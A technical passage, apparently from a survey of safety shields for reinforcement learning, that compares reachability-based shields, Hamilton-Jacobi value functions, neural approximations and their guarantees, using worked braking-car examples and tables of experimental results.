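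The ten-variable quadrotor needs only one set because its model is a simplified description of a planned trajectory, not the full flight dynamics. The largest full nonlinear model in these tests has six variables, and engineers have used grid solvers on systems at least that large. The claim that the shield suits high-dimensional systems therefore rests mainly on the n⁵ formula and on tests of the reachability algorithm alone, such as Althoff's nine-variable model of mitochondria.

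The mixed-integer program is NP-hard, but its difficulty depends more on the number of obstacles and switches than on the state dimension. In the slowest experiment, solving it took 0.14 s on average. A car driving at 10 m/s travels 1.4 m in that time, so the shield must account for this delay.

Kochdumper and colleagues describe a standard solution in which the shield reserves a fixed computing time, predicts which states the system can reach in that time, and plans from that set instead of the current state. If the solver does not finish in time, the system continues with the previous safe plan or carries out a fail-safe maneuver. The loss of accuracy can be small. If process noise changes the car's deceleration by up to 1 m/s², a delay of 0.14 s adds about 1 cm of uncertainty in position and 0.14 m/s in speed.

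### Which errors each method makes

The shield's enclosure contains the true reachable set at every accuracy setting, so poor settings cost performance but not safety.

A grid solution converges to the exact value function as the spacing shrinks, but at a given spacing the solver provides no bound on its error. This error can make the computed safe set too large or too small. Mitchell and colleagues could measure their error only because their test problem had a known exact solution. Without an exact solution, an engineer can repeat the computation on a finer grid and compare the results, but halving the spacing in six dimensions takes 64 times as many points.

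Kochdumper and colleagues list four sources of conservatism in their shield, each with a remedy:

| Source of conservatism | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm encloses the reachable set instead of computing it exactly | Shorter time steps, or splitting the set | More steps, or more sets |
| The error sets cover all actions, not only the chosen one | Splitting the range of actions | One reachable set for each part |
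| The safety condition moves every face of an obstacle outward | An exact Minkowski sum | More faces, and so more switches |
| The shield fixes the form of the control law in advance | More constant segments | More factors to optimize |

They argue that these remedies can make all four errors arbitrarily small. Shorter time steps are not enough to do this for the first error. In the earlier pendulum example, replacing sin x by x causes an error of up to 0.021 in the rate of change. Over one second, this can accumulate to 0.021, whether the algorithm takes ten steps or a thousand. Halving the range of angles by splitting the set cuts this error to an eighth, but splitting in several directions multiplies the number of sets.

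Adding segments removes the fourth error only if there is no process noise. More segments can approximate any plan fixed in advance, but not a controller that reacts to disturbances, like the one the earlier cart example required.

An exact Hamilton-Jacobi solution has none of these four errors. But for most systems with more than six variables, the practical choice is between a conservative enclosure and an approximate value function.

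### The test against another reachability shield

The closest earlier method is reachability-based trajectory safeguard (RTS), by Shao, Chen, Kousik and Vasudevan. It also computes reachable sets that depend on the action, but it uses a simplified model to generate smooth trajectories, which a low-level controller makes the real robot follow. RTS looks for a safe action by sampling actions at random and checking them against the constraints, which often fails when the action has many components.

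Kochdumper and colleagues compared the two shields on the three-dimensional quadrotor, using the simplified model and the trained agent from the RTS work. The action is the peak velocity, at most 5 m/s, which the quadrotor reaches after 1.5 s before braking to a standstill by the end of the 3 s horizon. The agent had to fly through 100 tunnels, each 100 m long with randomly generated boxes inside.

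Both shields intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps, or 88%. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with the polynomial-zonotope shield and 1.22 m/s with RTS, a difference of about 7%. Kochdumper and colleagues expect smaller corrections to make the agent more likely to complete its task, but they do not report how often the quadrotor got through the tunnel or how long either shield took to compute.

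The result also provides little evidence about polynomial zonotopes. At any given time, the simplified model's velocity is linear in the action, so an ordinary zonotope would describe its effect almost as well. The smaller correction probably comes from using optimization instead of random sampling.

### Splitting a system into smaller ones

Some systems consist of parts that do not affect each other. A simple quadrotor model has a position and a velocity in each of two horizontal directions, and each direction has its own control. A four-variable grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points, but two separate two-variable grids have 20,000 in total. Chen and Tomlin reduce the computation from scaling with kⁿ to scaling with k^m, where k is the number of points per variable, n is the total number of variables and m is the number of variables in the largest part.

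The method requires dynamics that do not change over time, and separate controls and disturbances for each part of the system. The unsafe set must be an intersection of conditions, one for each part. For example, two quadrotors collide when they are too close in both directions at once.

Combining the tubes of the parts would be wrong, because the quadrotors might be close in one direction now and in the other direction later. The solver instead computes a value Vᵢ for each part i at each exact time s. It takes the largest value over the parts, because enough distance in one direction prevents a collision, and then the smallest result over time:

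V(x) = min over s of { max over i of Vᵢ(xᵢ, s) }

Chen and Tomlin present this result as exact, but it can miss unsafe states. For example, a vehicle that starts 1 m in front of a barrier 0.1 m thick and must move forward at 1 to 3 m/s will hit the barrier whatever it does. But for any single moment, it can choose a speed that puts it outside the barrier at that moment, so the formula gives a value of 0.475 m and the starting state counts as safe.

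The error comes from letting the vehicle choose a different plan for each moment. It does not occur if the disturbance can keep the system inside the unsafe set once it enters. It also does not occur when the task is to reach a goal without an opposing disturbance, because the controller then chooses both the plan and the arrival time.

Few robots separate into independent parts. A car's steering, for example, affects its motion in both directions.

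### Neural networks instead of grids

DeepReach, a method by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin, replaces the grid with a neural network. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has fewer than a million weights, so it takes far less memory than a six-variable grid. One version of DeepReach represents the value as

V(x, τ) = l(x) + τ·N(x, τ)

where l is the signed distance to the failure set, τ is the remaining time and N is the network's output. At τ = 0, the value equals l automatically. Training picks random states and times, measures how far V is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce this *residual*. It begins with short horizons and gradually lengthens them.

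The network never satisfies the equation exactly, and DeepReach penalizes positive and negative residuals equally. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that errors in the two directions have different consequences. For the braking car with disturbances, the correct value at 10 m/s is s − 12.5. If the network's value is 1 m too low, the filter brakes 1 m early, but if it is 1 m too high, the filter waits until the wall is 11.5 m away, and the car may crash.

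Their method, ConDR, builds part of the protection into the formula:

V(x, τ) = l(x) − τ·softplus(N(x, τ))

The softplus function is always positive, so the value can never exceed the current distance from failure. Training also pushes the residual below −ε, where ε is a safety margin, so that a small training error does not make the value too high. An additional loss term stops the network from rating every state as unsafe, which it did in one experiment that used neither this term nor the margin.

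Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the equation with the margin lies between V − ετ and V, where V is the true value. With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, this solution is at most 0.02 too low and never too high. The theorem does not cover the trained network, which only approximates the solution. If the network's residual were at most δ everywhere, subtracting δτ from its value would restore the guarantee.

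No finite sample can establish such a bound everywhere. Givens and colleagues drew 200,000 random points and obtained a δ that holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the space of states and times. The remaining 1% could include states near the boundary, where an error matters most.

One test of ConDR used two aircraft with six state variables in total. Because only the aircraft's relative motion matters, a three-variable grid solution provides the correct answer for comparison. DeepReach classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for ConDR. However, ConDR classified 0.65% of the safe states as unsafe, compared with 0.32% for DeepReach.

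The difference was smaller when the networks acted as safety filters. The aircraft started from states that the grid solution had confirmed as safe and faced a learned adversary. They collided in 16% of runs without a filter, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. With an exact value function and continuous control, there would be no collisions. On a quadrotor with 13 variables, the collision rates were 8.5%, 8.1% and 5.2%, although a collision may have been unavoidable from some of the starting states.

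### The discounted safety equation

Reinforcement learning can compute a safety value from experience, without solving a differential equation. The exact value in discrete time satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u V(x′) }

where x′ is the next state. This equation can have many false solutions. If a system stays in one state with l = 5, the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which holds for 5 but also for 0 and −100.

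Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore introduced a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max_u V(x′) }

In the example, only V = 5 satisfies this version. As with the discounted running cost, repeated updates now converge, because each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues obtain the same convergence property for a discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*.

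The discount also changes the computed value, and it can make an unsafe state look safer than it is. Suppose a system is on a path where every action leads to failure. The distance l is −1 at failure, 1 at the step before, and 2 at all earlier steps. The correct value is −1 everywhere on the path. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 0.1·1 + 0.9·(−1) = −0.8 one step before failure and 0.1·2 + 0.9·(−0.8) = −0.52 two steps before.

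| Steps before failure | l | Correct value | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −0.52 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 0.16 |

Five steps before failure, the system can no longer avoid failing but still has a positive value. If the agent can turn away no later than six steps before failure, a filter based on these values lets it miss that point.

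Raising γ to 0.99 means that a doomed state can falsely receive a positive value only when failure is at least 41 steps away, but it also makes learning much slower. After 100 updates, up to 37% of the initial error can remain, compared with 0.003% for γ = 0.9. The discounted running cost of Solanki and colleagues avoids the false rating because it preserves the sign of the value.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses the discounted equation to train one safety filter for several two-armed robots. The filter reduced collisions on a robot it was not trained on, but it has no formal guarantee.

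Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain convergence without a discount. They divide the horizon into time slices and work backward. In each slice, the value satisfies

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), (1 − β)·V(x, t + Δt) + β·max_u V(x + f·Δs, t) }

where Δt is the time between slices, Δs is the length of a short trial motion and β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). The formula comes from replacing the derivatives in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with differences. The value in the later slice is already known, so each update shrinks the error in the current slice by at least the factor β.

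On the doomed path, with β = 0.5, the values approach the correct −1 at every step as the number of slices grows. With only two slices, the state two steps before failure has a value of 0.25, so this method can also be too optimistic. Lee and colleagues prove that the error disappears as Δt and Δs shrink. For the trained network, their error bound depends on the largest fitting error over all states, which cannot be determined from training samples. They tested systems with up to 40 variables. Their equation does not include a disturbance.

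### Results in up to 80 dimensions

The reported number of dimensions can be misleading. The highest among the methods that Ganai and colleagues review is 112, but most of those dimensions are LiDAR readings rather than variables that describe the robot's motion.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a system with 80 true state variables. Its method also trains backward in time, using a new network for each part of the horizon. To choose an action, it sets each control to its upper and lower limit in turn and compares the values of the resulting next states. This avoids computing the slopes of the value function, which neural networks often represent poorly. For the braking car, the method would compare no braking with full braking.

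In the 80-variable system, the controller can influence every variable except one, which affects the other 79. The method wrongly predicted success for 2.1% of the states from which the system must fail. A version of DeepReach matched this rate, and a reinforcement learning method had an error rate of 25.6%. Feng and colleagues could calculate these rates because the system decomposes into small parts with a known solution. This also makes it a much easier problem than a robot with 80 interacting variables.

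The 13-variable quadrotor, which must fly through a gate within strict speed limits, is a harder test. The network classified 3.7% of the state space as safe, which is plausible because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most random starting states. It also classified as unsafe about 20% of the states from which its own controller succeeded. Training took one hour.

Feng and colleagues then used random simulations to find a part of the safe set where at most 1% of the states lead to a violation. This part covered 3.65% of the state space, and the chance that the 1% limit is wrong is at most 10⁻¹⁰. No part of the two competing methods' safe sets passed the test.

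This guarantee applies to starting states drawn at random from the certified set. An agent running under a safety filter visits states in a different pattern, because an agent that keeps steering toward unsafe states spends much of its time near the set's boundary. The share of violations there could be much higher than 1%.

### Proving that a learned value function is safe

A proof has to cover every state, but it only needs to show that the states the network rates as safe form a control invariant set, as in the machine-checked proofs of Hellwig and colleagues. Each state in this set must satisfy the constraints and have an action that leads to a state in the set. The proof does not have to show that the network solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and the set may be smaller than the true safe set.

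In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply these conditions to a network that rates pairs of states and actions. They begin with discounted training, then repeatedly search for counterexamples and retrain the network on them. On all four small test systems, this produced a verified safe set for a network that multiplies a state signal by an action signal, but none for an ordinary network. The filter operates without a model of the system, but the proof requires one, and the model used has no disturbance.

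*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed backup controller to supply the safe action. Its value network has two layers of 32 neurons, and each neuron outputs either its input or zero. The verifier represents this choice with a binary variable, so the proof becomes a mixed-integer program like the one in the polynomial-zonotope shield, but the computer solves it before operation begins.

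To find counterexamples faster, Clement and colleagues search for regions, rather than single states, where the conditions fail. The table shows how many of the states from which the backup controller stays safe were in the certified set, and how long the refinement and proof took.

| System | State variables | Share of safe states certified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 108 s |
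| Unicycle | 3 | 95% | 1,287 s |
| RoboRacer car | 4 | 62% | 1,729 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 1,732 s |

For the cart-pole, the certified set excludes more than half of the states from which the backup controller is safe. Verification therefore reintroduces conservatism that an exact Hamilton-Jacobi solution would avoid, and these systems are small enough for grid solvers.

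The proof also applies to a neural network that imitates the system's motion under the backup controller. It holds for the real system only if the network matches that motion exactly throughout the certified set. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin for the difference, but their proofs do not include one. The conditions also do not include process noise.

In five simulated runs of the RoboRacer car with steering delay and disturbances, the car collided every time without a filter, four times with the backup controller alone, and never with the filter. But the filter also braked whenever the predicted state was outside the certified set, and the proof does not cover this braking rule.

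## Moving obstacles, new obstacles and safety beyond the planning horizon

A Hamilton-Jacobi filter relies on a value function for one unsafe set. In traffic, the unsafe set keeps changing because other cars move and new ones come into view. The polynomial-zonotope shield adapts to such changes more easily, but it checks plans only over a short horizon.

### Adding an obstacle

The forward reachable set does not depend on the obstacles, so when a sensor detects a new obstacle, the shield reuses the set it has already computed and checks whether the obstacle intersects it. Each intersection adds a constraint on the action and usually adds binary variables to the mixed-integer program.

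A value function depends on the obstacles because the solver starts from l(x), the distance to the failure set. A new obstacle changes l and can lower the value even at states far from the obstacle. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore object that the Hamilton-Jacobi approach needs a different backward reachable set for each unsafe set.

For obstacles known in advance, the objection does not hold. The function

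l(x) = min{ l₁(x), l₂(x), … }

is positive only where the robot is outside every obstacle, so a single solution covers all of them.

The merging has to happen before the solver runs. Suppose a vehicle moves forward at 10 m/s and can also move sideways at up to 1 m/s. Ten meters ahead, one barrier covers the sideways positions from −3 to 0.5 m and another covers those from −0.5 to 3 m. From position 0, the vehicle could pass either barrier alone with about half a meter to spare, but together they form a wall 6 m wide that it cannot avoid. Taking the minimum of two separately computed values would wrongly rate this state as safe. The shield requires one action to satisfy the constraints from both barriers, so it finds no safe action here.

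Solving for each obstacle separately is still convenient when the number of obstacles varies. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) learns a value function for the robot's motion relative to a single obstacle and combines one copy per obstacle while the robot is moving. The combination can fail to identify a state as unsafe when the robot can avoid each obstacle individually but not all of them at once.

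The objection does apply to obstacles that appear during operation. According to Derajić, computing one Hamilton-Jacobi solution can take seconds to minutes even for a robot with a few state variables, and a car at 10 m/s may have hit the new obstacle by then.

### Warm-started value functions

To save time, the solver can start from the old value function instead of from l. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) prove in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* that the converged result is never too high, so it never rates an unsafe state as safe. The result is also exact if the change can only lower the value, as when an obstacle appears. If the change can raise the value, as when an obstacle disappears, the solver may stop at a value that is too low, although this rarely happened in their tests.

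When an obstacle disappears, the old value function is too cautious, so the filter can safely use every intermediate result before the solver converges. If a new obstacle appears, however, the old values are too high and fall gradually, so the filter cannot safely use them until the solver has finished.

The savings were modest. The table gives computing times for a double integrator and, in the last row, a quadrotor model that splits into three smaller systems.

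| Change | Standard start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Larger unsafe set | 6.4 s | 6.0 s |
| Smaller unsafe set | 6.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Larger disturbance | 21.4 s | 7.7 s |
| Smaller disturbance | 6.0 s | 11.7 s |
| Ten-variable quadrotor, higher mass and larger disturbance | 3.7 h | 2.8 h |

Herbert and colleagues report an overall speedup of 1.6, most of which comes from the case with a larger disturbance. The braking car example suggests why the speedup is so small for a new obstacle. If the wall is 5 m closer than expected, the value at 10 m/s, with the same disturbance as before, has to fall from s − 12.5 to s − 17.5. The lower value depends on where the car stops, 2.5 s after it begins to brake, so the solver has to work back through those 2.5 s whichever function it starts from.

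*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) treats all space that the sensors have not yet seen as an obstacle, so new measurements can only free up space. The old safe set therefore stays valid while the computer calculates the next one, and a slow update makes the robot more cautious but not less safe.

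They also update the value function only where it changes. The algorithm starts with a list of the grid points that have just become free and their neighbors. After each time step of the solver, it removes the points whose value no longer changes and adds the neighbors of the rest, until the list is empty. For a Dubins car with a simulated camera and one of two planners, a full solution took 45.7 s on average, a warm-started one 26.3 s and a local update 0.6 s. Across all combinations of two planners and two sensors, local updates took 0.6 to 1.2 s and wrongly added at most about 0.5% of the states to the unsafe set.

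Bajcsy and colleagues used this filter with a learned planner that picks the robot's next position from a camera image. In a test on a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the robot hit a chair when it used the planner alone and reached the goal when the filter was added. They had mapped the room beforehand and revealed only the part within the camera's view, which avoided the delays and errors of live mapping. In a simulated building, the filter made the robot turn on the spot in front of a doorway to see more before going through.

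The robot must always be able to stop within the space it has seen. A car that has a clear view of 20 m and can reliably brake at 4 m/s² must stay below about 12.6 m/s. The method also assumes that nothing moves and that the sensors make no errors within their range. If a person walks into space that the robot has already marked as free, the old safe set is no longer valid.

Another option is to solve for many possible environments in advance. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) treats each parameter that may change, such as the strength of a disturbance, as an extra state variable. During operation, the robot looks up the value for the current parameters. Each parameter adds a dimension, so the approach depends on solvers that can handle many dimensions. It also covers only changes that the engineer anticipated.

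Derajić trains neural networks on Hamilton-Jacobi solutions for representative environments. The networks take the current sensor view and output a nonnegative correction, which the robot subtracts from the distance to the nearest obstacle. The robot therefore never classifies a position inside a detected obstacle as safe. If the correction is too small, however, it can still classify a state as safe when it can no longer stop in time.

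### Obstacles that move

If the engineer knows how an obstacle will move, the distance l can depend on time, and one solution covers the whole motion. The multi-time method of Doshi and colleagues extends this to all start and end times. But if a sensor first detects an obstacle after 3 s, the solver has to start again at the final time T and work back to the present.

A robot can't know how other drivers will move, so it needs a prediction, and the prediction determines how much space it must keep. For example, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² follows another car, both at 10 m/s. If the car in front is certain to hold its speed, the following car needs no gap. If the car in front may brake at up to 8 m/s², it can stop within 6.25 m while the following car needs 10 m, so the gap must be at least 3.75 m even with an instant reaction. If the car in front might stop instantly, the gap must be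 10 m. In a dense crowd, assuming the worst case for everyone's movement can leave a robot with no permissible way forward, which Derajić calls the freezing robot problem.

Kochdumper and colleagues use SPOT, a tool that computes all the positions other road users could occupy without breaking traffic rules. The shield treats these positions as unsafe sets that change over time, so it accounts for any legal turn or lane change without predicting which one a driver will make. The guarantee does not cover collisions with drivers who run a red light or swerve into the wrong lane.

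These sets grow quickly with the horizon. A fast car that can speed up or brake at 8 m/s² can be up to 2.6 m ahead of or behind its expected position after 0.8 s, and up to 16 m after 2 s. A short horizon therefore leaves the agent more room to drive.

### The driving experiment

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the shield in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a database of motion-planning problems for autonomous cars. In each scenario, the car had to reach a goal set without hitting other vehicles. The agent, which had trained without the shield, controlled acceleration and steering. It observed the car's state, the distances to the goal and to the edges of the lane and road, and the states of surrounding vehicles.

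The shield planned two constant segments over its 0.8 s horizon and replanned every 0.4 s. It used precomputed reachable sets, so the times in the table cover only the optimization.

| Controller | Collisions | Goal reached | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) | – |
| Agent with shield | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) | 0.043 s |
| Agent with shield and grouped constraints | 0 | 1,924 (96.20%) | 0.035 s |

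In one scenario, the agent without the shield changes lanes too early and hits a truck in the next lane, but with the shield it changes lanes just in time and reaches the goal.

The shield increased the number of successful runs by 18. Preventing ten collisions accounts for at most ten of these, so at least eight runs that had failed without a collision must also have succeeded with the shield. Kochdumper and colleagues do not explain this improvement, but it shows that the corrections rarely kept the agent from its goal. However, an agent that collides in only one scenario out of 200 may not need many corrections.

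The experiment had no collisions, but the basic shield is proven safe only up to the end of its planning horizon. Kochdumper and colleagues describe two ways to extend the guarantee, but do not list either among the features used in this experiment.

### How a safe plan can end in an unavoidable crash

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 12 m away and can brake at 5 m/s². Its shield uses the same horizon and replanning interval. The agent proposes not to brake. After 0.8 s the car would still be 4 m from the wall, so the shield accepts the plan.

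After 0.4 s, the car is 8 m from the wall and needs 10 m to stop. A crash is now unavoidable, but the shield still finds a plan that passes its check, because full braking would leave the car 1.6 m from the wall after another 0.8 s. The car brakes fully for 0.4 s, which brings it to 4.4 m from the wall at 8 m/s. Even with full braking, it would now travel another 4.8 m within the horizon, so the shield finds no safe plan. The shield detects the problem 0.6 s after the last moment when the car could have avoided the crash.

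A longer planning horizon gives earlier warning, but it takes more computing time and enlarges the sets that other cars might occupy. The plan can still end at high speed in front of an obstacle, so the planner also needs a condition on how the plan ends.

### Ending in a stop and keeping the last plan

The simplest such condition is that every plan must end with the robot stopped in a safe place. The car's plan is then the agent's action for 0.4 s, followed by full braking. If the car is moving at 10 m/s and the agent's action is not to brake, the car travels 4 m before braking and 10 m while braking, or 14 m in total. The shield accepts this plan 15 m from the wall but would have rejected it at 12 m.

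After the first 0.4 s, the car is 11 m from the wall. Another 0.4 s without braking, followed by full braking, would again require 14 m, so the shield corrects the action to a braking rate of about 3.7 m/s², the lowest that still lets the car stop in time. If the solver fails to find this correction, the car follows the rest of its old plan, braking fully and stopping 1 m from the wall. At every step, the car therefore has either a new plan that ends in a safe stop or the remainder of an old one, so it stays safe indefinitely even though each plan covers only a few seconds.

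Keeping the last plan is much less useful if it does not end in a stop. In the driving experiment, each plan covered 0.8 s and the shield replaced it after 0.4 s. If replanning failed, the old plan would remain valid for only 0.4 s more. A car braking at 5 m/s² slows by 2 m/s in that time.

Requiring a stop also has drawbacks. In the example, the plan lasts up to 2.4 s, three times the horizon of the driving experiment, and the shield must check it against everything other cars could do in that time. A car stopped in the middle of an intersection may still be in the way of traffic, so its final position must stay clear of other cars' predicted positions for as long as it stands there.

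The old plan remains safe only if the predictions behind it were correct. New measurements of a car that obeys the rules can only narrow down where it may go. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck and the prediction did not allow for anyone there, the old plan may lead to a collision. Bajcsy and colleagues treat hidden areas as occupied when dealing with stationary obstacles. Doing the same for moving obstacles would require the prediction to include anyone who might come out of those areas.

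A separate fail-safe planner can also take over when the shield finds no safe action. To give a guarantee, it must already have a verified maneuver at that moment, because if it only then starts looking for one, the car may already be too close to the wall. The fallback need not be a stop on the spot. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) considers a robot that knows several safe regions in advance but detects obstacles only within sensor range.

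### Allowing for computing time

Kochdumper and colleagues allow for computing time by planning from the states the robot could be in at the end of a reserved period.

Suppose the shield replans every 0.4 s and reserves the last 0.1 s for computing the next plan. After 0.3 s, it measures the state and computes all the states that the current plan could lead to at 0.4 s, including the effects of process noise and measurement error. It then searches for a plan that is safe from every state in this set. If the solver finishes in time, the new plan begins at 0.4 s. Otherwise, the robot continues with the old plan.

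The prediction of other cars must also cover the extra 0.1 s, because it uses measurements taken when the computation began. The average solving time of 0.043 s would fit within the reserved time, but some solves may still take much longer, especially for mixed-integer programs. If every plan ends in a safe stop, a delay cannot cause a crash, though it can make the car brake unnecessarily.

### Invariant sets and converged value functions

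Some systems cannot end a plan by stopping. An airplane has to keep moving, and wind constantly pushes a hovering quadrotor away from its position. Their plans can instead end in a robust control invariant set, a set of states in which a suitable controller can keep the system indefinitely.

Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis*, search for such a set S together with its controller. They only need to check that the controller brings the system safely back into S within one step, whatever the disturbance, because the next step starts from S again.

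The earlier cart follows x′ = u + d, where u lies between −1 and 1 and d between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller measures x every 0.1 s and holds u = −x until the next measurement. At the next measurement, the cart is at 0.9x, plus or minus at most 0.05. If it starts between −1 and 1, it stays within the allowed interval during the step and ends between −0.95 and 0.95. Since it ends inside the range it started from, the same calculation applies to every later step, and the cart is safe for all time.

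For nonlinear systems, Schäfer and Althoff start from a small zonotope around a steady state. They repeatedly move its center and rescale its generators to maximize its volume, while adjusting the controller. Polynomial zonotopes describe how the set moves during one step. The optimization uses approximate reachable sets to save time, so the algorithm checks the final result with a true over-approximation. The algorithm worked for systems with up to ten state variables.

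In a static world, the largest invariant set is the set of states where the converged Hamilton-Jacobi value function satisfies V(x) ≥ 0. A filter that uses this function needs no plan and no horizon. The function can also supply the end condition for a forward shield. For the car without disturbance, V = s − v²/10. If the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant rate b for 0.8 s, it ends at a distance of 4 + 0.32b and a speed of 10 − 0.8b. Requiring V ≥ 0 there gives b ≥ 3.54 m/s². Without this condition, the shield would accept b = 0. The horizon can stay at 0.8 s because the value function covers all later times.

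Derajić adds learned value functions to model predictive control in this way. In simulations and on real robots, the resulting controllers avoided collisions better than those using distance-based or hand-designed conditions, especially with short horizons and moving obstacles. The learned values are approximate, so they do not provide the guarantee an exact value function would.

In an environment that keeps changing, the value function does not settle at a fixed value for each state. If a known period of movement is followed by a static one, one can still use the static period's value function as the terminal condition for the period with movement, as Hirsch and colleagues did with their linked tasks. For example, if a truck will cross the road during the next 5 s and only a wall will remain after that, the solution rejects states from which the car could avoid the truck but not the wall.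 Ordinary traffic has no such known final state, so a car's plan has to end in a place that will stay safe under the rules other drivers are assumed to follow.

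## What safety constraints do to the learning

In the racecar and traffic experiments, Kochdumper and colleagues trained their agents without a shield and added one afterwards. A shield can also run during training, which changes the agent's experience and therefore the policy the agent learns.

### Shielding only the finished policy, or the training too

Training without a shield is simpler, and crashes in a simulator do no harm, but the agent may learn a policy that depends on unsafe actions. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 s through a narrow gap or in 15 s by a detour, and the shield cannot verify any action that leads through the gap. An agent trained without the shield learns to use the gap. If the engineer then adds the shield, the robot drives up to the gap and stops, because it never learned the detour. With the shield on during training, the agent can earn the reward only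 by taking the detour. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) recommends safeguards even in simulated training for this reason.

On a real machine the shield has to be on from the start of training, which adds computing time. At the average solving times from the earlier experiments, 400,000 training steps would take an extra 27 minutes for the quadrotor in a vertical plane (0.004 s per step) and almost 16 extra hours for the racecar (0.14 s per step).

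### Three agents on a quadrotor

Kochdumper and colleagues compared three agents on a simulated 27 g quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The task is to follow a reference path, but part of the path lies inside the unsafe region, so an agent cannot track it perfectly and stay safe. All three agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The baseline agent received no information about the constraints, the second lost reward for each violation, and the third trained with the shield, which planned 0.5 s ahead with a constant action and replanned every 0.02 s.

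| Agent | Steps to convergence | Violations in training | Violations at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400,000 | Yes | Yes, but none with the shield added |
| Penalty for violations | 2 million | Yes | Yes |
| Trained with the shield | 400,000 | None | None with the shield |

Adding the shield to the baseline after training was enough for safety. The third agent, which trained with the shield, flew a smoother path than the shielded baseline.

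The comparison covers one penalty on one task. A larger penalty might have prevented the violations at deployment, but it would probably have worsened tracking. It could not have prevented every violation in training, because an agent receives the penalty only after violating a constraint. Kochdumper and colleagues conclude that the third agent could also train on a real quadrotor. That would require correct noise bounds and a guarantee that extends beyond the half-second horizon.

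### What the learner records after a correction

After each step, a learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A correction leaves two actions to choose from. Suppose the car from the earlier example can safely brake at 4 to 5 m/s², the agent proposes 3, and the shield applies 4. The reward r and the next state always result from braking at 4, but Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record the step:

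| Name | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3 | r |
| Adaption penalty | 3 | r minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 4 | r |
| Both | 3 in one record, 4 in another | r minus a penalty for 3, r for 4 |

Recording the proposed action suits on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that their data come from the current policy. The corrected action is the one that caused the outcome, but the policy might rarely have chosen it. Off-policy algorithms tolerate this mismatch better because they can learn from actions from any source.

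The type of shield also determines which actions the agent experiences. If only braking rates between 4 and 5 m/s² are safe, an untrained agent that chooses uniformly between 0 and 5 proposes an unsafe rate in 80% of cases. Projection changes all of these proposals to exactly 4, so the agent experiences harder braking only in the other 20% of cases. Replacement by a random safe action spreads the unsafe proposals evenly between 4 and 5. Masking rescales the agent's whole distribution to fit the safe range, keeping its shape.

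Krasowski and colleagues published the first benchmark of all three methods as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. They used five learning algorithms from 2013 to 2018, counting discrete and continuous PPO separately, and ran each with ten random seeds. The tasks were to balance an inverted pendulum and to stabilize a quadrotor. All methods used the same robust control invariant set to decide which actions were safe, so differences in the results come from how the shield changed actions.

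Every shielded agent stayed safe, while the unshielded ones still violated constraints after training converged. On the quadrotor, with naive records and averaged over the algorithms, agents trained with random replacement earned the most reward and relied least on the shield. Penalizing corrections further raised the reward for replacement and projection, above the unshielded agents' average. Recording the corrected action helped projection but hurt replacement, and the effect was pronounced with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement changes actions more, so the recorded action is less likely to be one the policy would have produced.

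They advise against projection unless an engineer already has a suitable controller to build it on, partly because small numerical errors often left its optimization problem without a solution. This advice is based on two tasks in which the system should settle at an equilibrium inside the safe set, so safety and performance mostly require the same actions. Later experiments included tasks where safety and performance conflict.

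### Many proposals, one executed action

Projection changes braking proposals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 m/s² to 4, so they all lead to the same reward and next state. Markgraf and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) call this *action aliasing*. It removes the information that a proposal of 3 was closer to being safe than a proposal of 0.

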